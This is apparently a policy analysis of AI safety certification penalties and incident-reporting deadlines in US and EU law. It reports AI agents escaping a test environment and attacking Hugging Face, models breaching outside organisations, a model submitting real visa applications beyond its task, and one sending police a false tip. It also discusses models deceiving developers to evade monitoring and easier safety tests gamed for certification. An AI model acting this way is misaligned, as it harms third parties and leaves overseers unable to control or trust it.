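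The department's penalties can be heavy for small firms. In August 2026 it announced a $250,000 settlement with Order Express, a money transmitter. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) puts this at about 3.3 percent of the company's revenue, and probably more. The same share of $65 billion in revenue would be over $2 billion, while the $1 million maximum for a first violation under the state AI laws would be about 0.0015 percent. A settlement of $2.25 million, the amount two Delta Dental companies agreed to in April 2026 (Pillsbury 2026), would also be a minor expense for a leading AI developer.

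These cases also suggest that false certifications can go unnoticed until a security incident prompts an investigation. The investigation of Order Express began after a ransomware attack in September 2022 encrypted just over half of its servers, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). The department found that the company had never carried out an adequate risk assessment. Nobody outside Healthplex seems to have noticed its missing control during the four years its certifications covered.

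Regulators can't rely on accidents to expose false statements about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the accident could be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. That approach is tolerable only when the harm is limited, as with a hacked email account at a dental insurer. For AI models, regulators would have to detect false statements through inspections, outside auditors or employees who speak up.

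### Whether investors believed sworn accounts

A certification could be useful even if regulators rarely enforced it, if it helped outsiders tell reliable companies from unreliable ones. An SEC order of 27 June 2002, issued shortly before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, provides a natural experiment for testing this. It required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. Most had until 14 August. If investors learned something new from the oaths, share prices should have moved when the officers signed or failed to sign.

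Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with the August deadline and found that share prices did not react when companies certified, or on the day after the deadline for those that hadn't. Haslem's explanation, in an article from Florida State University (2007), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". The companies that did not certify were already in bankruptcy proceedings or well-publicised accounting trouble, so their failure to sign is unlikely to have surprised investors.

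Other researchers dispute the finding. Griffin and Lont (2003), in *Taking the Oath*, found that share prices moved more than usual, up or down, around the order and the certifications. They argue that Bhattacharya and his co-authors missed this because their comparison average included the certification days themselves. But larger movements don't show that investors trusted the accounts more. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin suggested that investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what the new rules would cost. A later paper, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), did find that the shares of certifying companies rose on average.

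The most detailed evidence of a positive reaction comes from banks. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 of the 44 bank holding companies subject to the order. She calculated each bank's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what movements in bank shares generally would predict. On the day a bank certified, the average abnormal return was between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

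Shares in banks that certified at least five days early rose more, by 0.8 to 1 percent. Hirtle suspected that the first certifications had reassured investors about the other banks. When two banks certified on 31 July, shares in banks that had not yet certified also rose. Adding that day's gain to the gain on each bank's own certification day gave a total of 0.85 to 1 percent. As a check, she looked at the 25 next-largest banks, which did not have to certify, and found no significant gain on the same days.

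Banks that were harder for outsiders to judge tended to gain more. This was true of banks with many easily traded assets, which they can swap for riskier ones between reports, and of banks with more loans that are hard to value. This might explain why the banks reacted when the larger group did not. The result is fragile because it covers only 40 companies and depends on counting the July gain as an effect of certification.

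Frontier developers are probably harder to judge from outside than banks, so outsiders might learn more from a developer's sworn statement than from a supermarket chain's. But the Federal Reserve was already reviewing the banks' accounts and spot-checking the figures behind them. Investors may have trusted the oath partly because a bank that lied was fairly likely to be caught. AI developers have no comparable supervisor in the United States.

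Share prices also measure only what investors believed. Many of the accounts that officers swore to in 2002 were already public, so the order could have little effect on how companies had prepared them. Because more than 95 percent of the companies with the August deadline certified on time, a signature was little help in telling honest companies from dishonest ones.

Voluntary certification may distinguish companies with accurate accounts from the rest better than mandatory certification does. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to certify were less likely to inflate their earnings. Companies with accurate accounts have less to lose by volunteering, so this doesn't show that signing made any company more accurate. When every company has to sign, signing no longer helps identify the accurate ones, so certification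 can improve the information only by changing what companies do.

### What companies did after Sarbanes-Oxley

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for such a change in the accounts of 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005. They distinguished two ways a company can make its profits look better. It can manipulate its accounting, for instance by underestimating how many customers will fail to pay. Or it can manipulate the business itself by cutting research just before year-end, offering discounts to bring sales forward, or making more goods than it needs so that each one appears to cost less.

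Researchers looked for accounting manipulation by estimating the accruals (income and costs recorded before cash changes hands) normal for a company's industry, sales and equipment, and treating large departures as suspicious. They used similar estimates of normal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending to detect whether companies had changed their operations to alter reported earnings.

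Accounting manipulation rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell. Manipulation of business operations to change reported results had been declining over the long run, but it increased after the law. The same shift appeared among the companies most likely to have adjusted their results: those that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts.

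Changing how a company operates to meet an earnings target often harms shareholders more than manipulating its accounts, since a company that cancels useful research loses its benefits. But it is harder to detect, and the officer can still truthfully certify the accounts. In a 2005 survey of financial executives that Cohen and his co-authors cite, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target.

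The evidence that certification caused the shift is weak. Companies also faced angry investors, more cautious auditors and highly publicised prosecutions after 2002, and Cohen and his co-authors do not attribute the shift to the law alone. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) replicated the original paper with mixed success. It supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices of method. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but that accounting manipulation later returned to its earlier level.

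So it is uncertain how much companies switched from one kind of manipulation to the other, but such a switch is plausible and would be easy for AI developers. A developer afraid to misreport a test result could instead make the test easier to pass. It might train the model on similar questions until it learns to refuse them, give the testers less time to find a way around the safeguards, or raise the threshold in its published framework before the results come in. An officer could then truthfully certify every result, but the results would be a worse measure of the model's danger.

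If fear of signing a false statement led a company to strengthen its safeguards before release, the penalty would have changed how the company operates, as legislators want. However, a company could get the same certified score by making its model safer or by using an easier test, so the score alone would not show which it had done.

### Whether the act of signing makes people more honest

In the deterrence model, signers weigh gains against penalties. Psychologists have proposed that signing also works by reminding people of their own moral standards just as they are tempted to ignore them. If this is right, even an oath with little chance of enforcement could be worth requiring.

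The best-known evidence for this idea has been discredited. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. One of its three experiments used mileage reports from customers of a car insurer, who pay less if they drive less. Those who signed at the top appeared to report about 10 percent more miles.

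The original team later repeated the work with other researchers. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six experiments with about 5,800 people and found no benefit from signing at the beginning. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the original paper. The recorded mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, so about as many people appeared to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. The journal retracted the original paper that year.

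This episode discredits a claim about where to sign, but not every claim about oaths. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, Jacquemet and colleagues tested an oath on future managers, who sent messages to another player and could gain by lying. Participants who were offered the oath lied in 41 percent of messages, compared with 56 percent for those who were not, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard. However, the share of people who were honest in both versions of the game was more than three times as high among those offered the oath, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

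The oath affected selfish lies, which harmed the other player, much more than lies that benefited both players. This matters for AI because an officer may well convince herself that a false statement hurts nobody. She might believe the model is safe despite an alarming test, and that a delay would only help a less careful competitor.

A related experiment, *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, asked online workers to flip a coin and report the number of heads. Workers could lie about the result, or shirk by making up a number without flipping the coin. Taking an oath reduced the largest lies but not the shirking. If officers behave similarly, an oath might discourage them from misreporting a test but would not make them run it, so the law would still need to impose a duty to inquire.

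*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of honesty oaths so far. The researchers recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they earned money and then declared their income. The researchers taxed declared income at 35 percent and gave the tax to the Red Cross, so people who declared less kept more. Some participants took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

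The wording made a considerable difference. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives these results for five of the groups:

| Oath | Average share of tax due that participants paid |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| Promise of honesty "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% |
| General promise to give honest information in the study | 85.0% |
| The general promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% |
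| Promise to give honest information when reporting final income | 89.7% |

The share of people who under-declared fell from 31.3 to 18.5 percent with the most specific oath, which is another reason to have officers swear to particular facts. Reminding people that misreporting is forbidden also worked well, which suggests printing the penalty for perjury next to the signature. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a regulator should probably test its wording before adopting it.

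How and when people took the oath mattered less. The preprint found no significant difference between retyping an oath and ticking a box, although a Max Planck Society summary, *Oath against tax evasion*, recommends retyping. People who took the oath just before declaring their income were slightly more honest than those who took it at the start, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

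This trial's more than forty authors include Dan Ariely and Nina Mazar, who also co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper. According to the preprint, Zickfeld alone managed and analysed the data.

Other work suggests smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty, but commitment to another individual does not* reports experiments in which oaths reduced dishonesty only slightly, and in one, people who took the oath were more dishonest. According to the paper, earlier studies often found no effect, especially outside the laboratory.

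These participants played alone for small sums and faced no punishment, whereas a chief executive signing a safety certification has large sums at stake, colleagues who expect her to sign, and lawyers who drafted the statement. She will also sign again every year, and a reminder may lose its force once it becomes routine. Careful wording adds almost no burden, so it makes sense to use it, but there is no good evidence that it could make up for a penalty that is too small.

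### Safety claims without an accounting standard

Most of the evidence from finance depends on detailed standards for checking what an officer certifies, which AI lacks. For a company's accounts, accounting standards define what counts as revenue and when the company may record it. If the company books a sale that never happened, an investigator can compare the entry with the rule and show that the accounts are wrong. New York's cybersecurity regulation similarly specifies which controls a firm must have.

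No comparable standard exists for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Two developers could test the same model for its ability to help with biological weapons and reach opposite conclusions. One might ask it a few hundred multiple-choice questions, while the other might have biologists work with it for a month with its safeguards switched off. Officers at both companies could honestly swear to their results, so penalties for false statements would not bring the conclusions closer together.

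Penalties are therefore most likely to improve the factual parts of a safety claim, which resemble entries in financial accounts. There is much less reason to expect them to improve a developer's conclusion that a risk is acceptable.

Penalties for false factual statements could even make developers' conclusions about safety less reliable, if developers respond by choosing easier tests. A regulator could limit this by requiring each developer to file its tests and thresholds before the results are known, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. The officer would later certify the result of every listed test. Anyone could compare the two documents to see whether the company had dropped a test or raised a threshold, and the officer would have to explain any such change in a statement for which she was accountable.

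## Which incidents must be reported, and when the deadline starts

A developer cannot choose when an incident happens, so a reporting law has to specify which events count and how soon the developer must report them to the government. The deadlines in the American laws and bills range from 24 hours to 15 days. The length of a deadline alone is a poor guide to how strict a law or bill is, because the deadlines start at different moments and apply to different events.

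### From the event to the report

An incident report involves four moments. An incident occurs, such as an intruder copying a model's weights. Someone at the developer later detects it. The company then judges whether the law requires a report, which may take discussion among engineers, lawyers and executives. Finally, it sends the notice.

Suppose an intruder copies an AI developer's model weights on 1 March 2027. An engineer finds clear evidence of the theft in the access logs on 18 March, the company's lawyers conclude on 24 March that it must be reported, and the company reports it on 26 March. Under a 72-hour limit, the report is five days late if the time runs from the engineer's discovery, but a day early if it runs from the lawyers' conclusion. If the limit were seven days from discovery, the report would be one day late, and if it were 15 days, the report would be a week early. None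 of these deadlines covers the 17 days between the theft and its discovery.

### What starts each deadline

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define discovery. A company could argue that it has not discovered a *critical safety incident* until it knows that the event meets the legal definition. In the example, that would move the start of the 15 days from 18 to 24 March.

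The New York State Legislature tried to prevent this in the RAISE Act by giving its 72-hour deadline two possible starting points: when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The Act joins the two with "or" and does not specify which prevails. A developer might claim the later one, but that would make the second starting point almost pointless, so the regulator will presumably apply whichever comes first.

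The Illinois legislation and the FRONTIER Act use only the second starting point. It depends on what the facts would lead a reasonable person to believe, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by putting off a meeting. The deadline still doesn't start until the company learns those facts. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the engineer's discovery would probably count even if she told nobody. Information in a log that no one had opened probably would not count.

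Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, gives a developer seven days from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. This standard is slightly more lenient, since a developer could have all the relevant facts without yet believing what they imply. The Secretary of Commerce could shorten the deadline, and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

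The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains. The Code also allows ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

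| Text | Deadline | What starts it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
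| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days at most | Knowing or reasonably believing | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Not specified | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | EU AI Office |

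The three state laws add a 24-hour deadline for a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must report it to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, but the report goes to a law enforcement agency. The bill presents this as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so it is unclear whether the developer must also tell the Under Secretary, the official best placed to understand the incident. Read literally, the bill might not require that for the most urgent incidents.

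The EU AI Act has separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which include those that companies use to screen job applicants. Providers must report a serious incident to national authorities immediately after finding that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a Polish guide to these rules, gives an outer limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten if someone has died. According to the law firm Freshfields, the limit falls to two days for a widespread infringement. Investigating the cause slowly therefore does not extend the outer limit.

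That design works less well when several systems contribute to the harm. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on the high-risk rules for assuming that one system causes one incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to one another, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Frontier developers could face the same problem. If agents from three developers together bring down a network, each developer may reasonably doubt that its own agents were responsible, and perhaps none will think its deadline has started.

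### Which events count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

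Because of the injury requirement, a developer may not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model. If an intruder copies the weights in January and a criminal group uses them to cause an injury in November, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in November. By then, copies may have spread around the world. The developer also has to connect the injury with the theft before it has anything to report.

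The requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is interfering with a hospital's equipment, but no patient has been hurt yet. The danger is imminent, but the loss of control is not a critical safety incident until it causes an injury. Until then, the rule does not require the developer to notify anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

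The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, removes the injury requirement for both stolen weights and loss of control. It counts any unauthorised access to the weights, which may be too broad, since a developer might have to file a report when an employee opens a folder without permission. The bill does not define "loss of control", which could cover every action a model takes outside the limits its developer set, or only cases in which the developer tries to stop the model and fails.

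The four texts treat deception in nearly the same way. They exclude deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it, since developers would otherwise have to report their own research. They also exclude lies to customers, because only deception against the developer counts. The hardest condition to apply is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model hides a failed step from the engineers supervising it, one developer may treat this as a sloppy shortcut and another as evidence that its monitoring does not work. The developer makes this judgment first, and the regulator may never hear of the episode unless the developer reports it.

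Moran's bill has no such condition. It covers behaviour indicating that a model is trying to deceive its evaluators or operators, avoid oversight or resist shutdown. Attempts to steal model weights also count if the developer thinks they had a credible chance of success. The bill also covers some discoveries about a model's abilities, such as a test result showing that it could materially help someone build a biological weapon. In that case, the seven-day deadline would start from the test result, even though nothing had gone wrong.

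Only Moran's bill covers near-misses. It applies when the harm was reasonably likely, posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented without any help from the developer's own safeguards. For example, if a model was about to send its weights to an outside server and a chance network failure stopped it, the developer would have to report the incident. If the developer's monitoring system blocked the transfer, this clause would not apply, but the attempt might be reportable under another clause.

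| Text | Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Loss of control, nobody hurt | Deception of the developer | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No | No | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, and credible attempts | Yes, and attempts to evade control | Yes | Some |
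| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Only with a listed harm or breach | Only with a listed harm or breach | No |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The argument for including near-misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. However, frontier models misbehave in small ways all the time, and a regulator that received thousands of trivial reports could miss the important ones. Moran's requirement that the harm would have been serious is a sensible way to limit the number of reports. His exclusion of cases in which safeguards worked is harder to justify, because a regulator would want to know if a developer was relying on its last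 safeguard to prevent serious harm every week.

### Whether Europe's rules covered the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that had left an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

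The dispute concerns Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the attack outside the EU's reporting rules, since it happened during a test before release. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan such a test, though its agents reached real systems. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption's limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

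Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible explanation is that the incident involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an unreleased one, and a provider's reporting duties apply to a model once it is on the market. If only the unreleased model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, so the next incident could easily involve no released model.

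On this reading, the AI Office's right to be told of the attack depended on which models OpenAI happened to include in the test. This makes little sense as policy, because unreleased models are often a developer's most capable and their safeguards may be unfinished.

Despite the exemption, reporting duties could apply to an unreleased model in two ways. First, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that deploying a system internally counts as putting it into service, so the exemption covers only what happens before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the duties would cover a model that employees use for their daily work, but perhaps not one still under evaluation. Second, the Code of Practice requires signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident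 reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed the Code, but a company that has not could still rely on the exemption.

The Code sets its deadlines by the type of damage, so even an incident involving a released model may have no deadline if nobody can identify the harm. OpenAI filed another EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but according to TNW, nobody has explained which obligation it was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing and no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the deadlines obviously applied, even though the most important fact for a regulator may be that a model did something nobody intended.

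The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. The question about numbers suggests that the Commission was not confident it had heard about every incident.

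### The federal guidance of October 2026

The United States still has no federal statute requiring frontier developers to report these incidents, but the executive branch began asking for reports in October 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed several episodes in which its models took unintended actions during tests, and a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose any such incident immediately and repair the harm quickly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

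The task force's demand that developers report incidents "immediately" is not a law, even though it sounds stricter than a 72-hour deadline. It also didn't specify which incidents counted or what would start the deadline. Developers that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but if one waited three weeks, officials could not penalize the delay and would have no agreed date from which to measure it.

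The day after Michael's appointment, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published more careful definitions in a set of voluntary practices. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

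Unlike the state laws, this doesn't require that anyone be hurt or that the model deceive anyone. An agent that openly ignores the limits of its task can cause a control incident.

The definition excludes cases in which an attacker was the primary cause, for example by hiding instructions for the agent in a web page. Hoefer explains that in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An agent breaking into another company's servers without being told to would be both. Knowing whether an attacker was the primary cause helps with diagnosis, since a developer may need to retrain a model that misbehaves by itself but improve its filters if outsiders are manipulating the model. It is less useful for deciding whom to warn, because the owner of the servers needs to know in either case.

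The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Unlike the near-miss clause in Moran's bill, this definition does not depend on why the harm was avoided, so it would cover an escape attempt that the developer's own safeguards stopped. Developers can voluntarily share both incidents and near-misses with the agencies through channels the agencies set up.

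### When the deadlines would have started in 2026

The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 offer a test of these rules. The table gives the dates of four of them. The table has no column for a company's conclusion that the law required a report, because a company can disclose an incident voluntarily without reaching that conclusion.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When it gave notice |
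|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, in public |
| Three Claude models breached outside organisations during cybersecurity tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, in public |
| An Anthropic model filed visa applications | May and August | By October | October, in public; Anthropic also told the government |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October, to the police |

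In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack before the developer did. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Hugging Face found that an AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and alerted the authorities without knowing whose agent it was. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that the agents were its own.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report this as a loss of control, with a deadline of 23 July if it first had sufficient facts on 20 July. Moran's bill would have given it until 27 July. That bill's exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit probably would not have applied. OpenAI might have cited it because this was a test of hacking ability, but the test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July and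 could have met either deadline by sending the same facts to the Commerce Department. The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have been 25 July.

The New York and Illinois laws use definitions that match California's, so no deadline would have started under them even if they had been in force. The only plausible argument for reporting under state law is that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. California's officials evidently did not accept that argument.

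Anthropic's breaches resemble the Hugging Face case but took longer to become public. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments with live internet access. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the affected tests dated back to April, so up to about three months passed before the public learned of the breaches. If Anthropic identified the breaches only in late July, even that delay would have been compatible with a 72-hour deadline.

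The visa case is harder to classify. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

No state deadline would have started, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether a deadline would have started depends on what "loss of control" means. Anthropic could presumably have stopped the model at any time if it had noticed, so a narrow reading would exclude the episode. Moran's bill covers behaviour that undermines operators' ability to control a model reliably. That might include this episode, although the model seems to have been trying to finish its assigned task.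 Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident under the October guidance. That guidance seems to fit best, since the model acted outside its instructions and did little damage.

In the last case, a model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a homicide. The same doubts about loss of control apply, but the length of the deadline might also have mattered. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. If those dates were 28 September and 2 October, for example, Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline but met Moran's seven-day one. Anthropic would not have had to notify the police under either bill's ordinary deadline, even though they were the people who could have acted on the false tip. None of the American texts requires a developer to notify the victim of an incident.

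| Text | Hugging Face attack | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No deadline, according to state officials | No deadline | No deadline |
| New York and Illinois, if in force | Probably no deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Probably due 23 July | Unclear | Unclear; due three days after detection if covered |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if enacted | Probably due 27 July | Possibly due seven days after detection | Possibly due seven days after detection |
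| EU Code of Practice | Disputed; due 25 July if covered | Probably no deadline | Probably no deadline |

### Slow detection

Philadelphia's police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline counted from discovery could have done little to shorten the delay. If the model sent the tip on 25 July, Anthropic found it on 24 September and the police heard on 1 October, the total delay was 68 days. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced it to 64 days, a 24-hour deadline to 62, and an instant report to 61.

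The visa case shows why the delay before discovery can matter more than the delay between discovery and reporting. If someone had noticed the applications in May, Anthropic could perhaps have prevented the ones in August. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents sooner, and may give it a slight reason not to look, since it never has to report an incident that nobody detects. The choice between 72 hours and 15 days affects the accuracy of a report more than its speed, because a longer deadline gives the company more time to investigate.

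A legislature could start the deadline when the developer *should* have discovered the incident. American health-privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would need a standard of diligence. A regulator could reasonably expect a developer to notice within a day that an agent in a supposedly isolated test had contacted a real website. It would be harder to set a date by which the developer should have recognised a subtle deception in millions of records.

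Better records would speed up detection more directly. The October guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs and asks developers to preserve evidence and reconstruct what their agents did. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. In the Hugging Face case, such tracing might have eliminated the four-day gap between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's discovery.

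All three state laws also let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but officials are only required to review developers' reports. In the EU, engineers and contractors can report anonymously to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a developer's model can file a complaint. According to Help Net Security, the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a victim with no business relationship with the developer could not use it to complain about a breach of those duties.

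Regulators could at least measure slow detection if every report gave the dates of both the incident and its discovery. The state laws require the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, so a report with only the required contents would not show whether the developer met its deadline. Moran's bill requires the date of discovery but does not expressly require the date of the incident. If reports also gave the date the developer decided to report, regulators could add the date of receipt and see how long each step took.

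## What short deadlines do to the accuracy of reports

A warning about an incident becomes less useful as time passes, while the account of its cause usually becomes more accurate. Suppose an intruder steals a developer's model weights through a flaw in software that several AI companies use. On day 3 the developer's engineers know that someone copied the weights, but they blame the wrong server. They find the real flaw on day 12. If the same intruder attacks a second developer on day 8, a report on day 3 could warn that company in time, despite the mistake about the server. A report on day 15 would identify the real flaw but arrive a week after the second attack.

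A legislature that requires only one report has to choose between speed and accuracy. A 72-hour deadline forces the developer to guess at the cause or leave it out, while California's 15-day deadline gives the developer time to find the cause but leaves others exposed in the meantime.

### Reporting in stages

The usual solution is to require a brief initial report of what the company knows, then supplemental reports that correct and complete it. In China, if a drug may have killed a patient, the manufacturer must notify the regulator within 24 hours and send a complete report within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators. The table shows one way to divide the contents of AI incident reports between the initial and supplemental reports.

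| Report | Possible timing | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in danger | What happened, whether it is continuing, which model was involved, who may be at risk, what the company has done to contain it | Warning others |
| Supplemental | After about ten days, and whenever important facts change | Extent of the damage, suspected cause, corrections to earlier reports | Directing the response |
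| Final | When the investigation ends | Confirmed cause with the evidence for it, full timeline, changes to the model or its safeguards | Preventing a repeat |

An initial report is safer to rely on if it separates observations from guesses. "Someone copied 400 gigabytes from the weights server on 18 March" will probably remain true. The company may later have to withdraw "we suspect a foreign government", but it won't have misled anyone if it labelled that statement as a suspicion.

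Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House bill, largely follows this approach. Each report would have to describe the incident, any known or suspected attacker or safeguard failure, and any implications for national security or public safety, but only "to the extent known at the time of submission". The Secretary of Commerce would have to write the rules so that companies can report before they have all the facts. Developers would then have to file supplemental reports as important information became available, including information about what they were doing to reduce the risk.

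The bill sets no deadline for those later reports, although the Secretary could add one. The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to amend its incident report. If amending is optional, a company that finds its first report was too reassuring will have little wish to correct it, even though these corrections matter most.

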